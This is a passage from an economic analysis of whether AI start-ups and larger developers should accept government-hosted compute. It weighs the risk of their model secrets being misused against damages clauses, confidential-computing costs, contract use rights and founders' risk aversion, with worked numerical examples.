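A promise not to read files wouldn't attract the foreign-owned start-up, because it objects to the burden of restrictions. Officials would probably do more to attract the domestic start-up by shortening the queue than by writing a new privacy law. The challenger needs both low exposure and few restrictions, but these aims can conflict because each extra access check may slow down its researchers.

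Fixed damages have to be larger for larger tenants. A payment of $10 million is 40 per cent of what misuse would cost the start-up, but only 0.4 per cent of the $2.5 billion it would cost the challenger. Even $1 billion in damages would raise the challenger's tolerance only to 1.3 per cent.

Confidential computing is also better value for the start-up than for the challenger. A 13 per cent slowdown would reduce the value of the start-up's free allocation by about $0.6 million, so the protection is worthwhile if it reduces exposure by at least 2.3 points. The challenger might pay an extra $130 million on a $1 billion bill, and exposure would have to fall by 5.2 points to justify that, although the same encryption may also prevent some theft. A company that would use confidential computing on a private cloud anyway would face no extra cost.

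Use rights belong in R rather than in d. If the contract lets the government publish the model, the developer gives up the model's secrecy when it signs. Under the Department of Energy's free user agreement, the start-up could lose most of its $50 million in exchange for $5 million of computing. To make that a good deal, the host would have to change the contract, because promises about how administrators behave wouldn't be enough.

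### Where the model breaks down

Nobody has measured d, and probably nobody can measure it precisely enough for the challenger, whose decision depends on whether the additional exposure is 0.5 or 1 per cent. Two well-informed lawyers could easily disagree by more than half a percentage point. A start-up has a much easier judgement to make, because it only needs to know whether the figure is below 18 per cent.

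Developers may also overestimate or underestimate the risk. Suppose the true risk for the start-up is 1 per cent, but its founder has just read about the June directive that shut off two of Anthropic's models and estimates 25 per cent. The company turns down the compute and gives up a benefit of about $4.25 million. Another founder might skip the login notice and assume that the risk is zero. A host could reassure the first founder with an advertising campaign that changes nothing at the facility, so founders should give more weight to safeguards that outsiders can check.

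**The model's use of averages may also understate founders' caution.** It treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $50 million as equal to a certain loss of $0.5 million, but a founder with one company might not. Suppose misuse would destroy all the value of the start-up's secrets and leave it with $1 million of other assets. Based on the average outcome, the start-up should accept an exposure of up to 9 per cent. Economists often assume that people care about proportional changes in their wealth, so that falling to a tenth of it hurts as much as a tenfold gain helps. A founder who thinks this way would accept only about 3.7 per cent.

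An investor with shares in a hundred start-ups can focus on the average outcome, and may urge the founder to take the chips. The founder also has to consider the other ways the company could fail. If it will run out of money without free computing, refusing the chips may be riskier than taking them, and they are worth more to the company than their market price.

**Losing access** is a separate risk. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance that the host will interrupt the challenger's work for three months. At $48 million a week, that adds about $19 million to the expected cost of restrictions, which is nearly all of the challenger's $20 million margin. The same risk adds only about $0.2 million to the start-up's expected cost.

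The model also treats each tenant separately, but one proven case of misuse would make all of them revise their estimates on the same day. If they all put the additional exposure at 5 per cent, most start-ups would still have reason to stay, but a challenger would start looking for another site.
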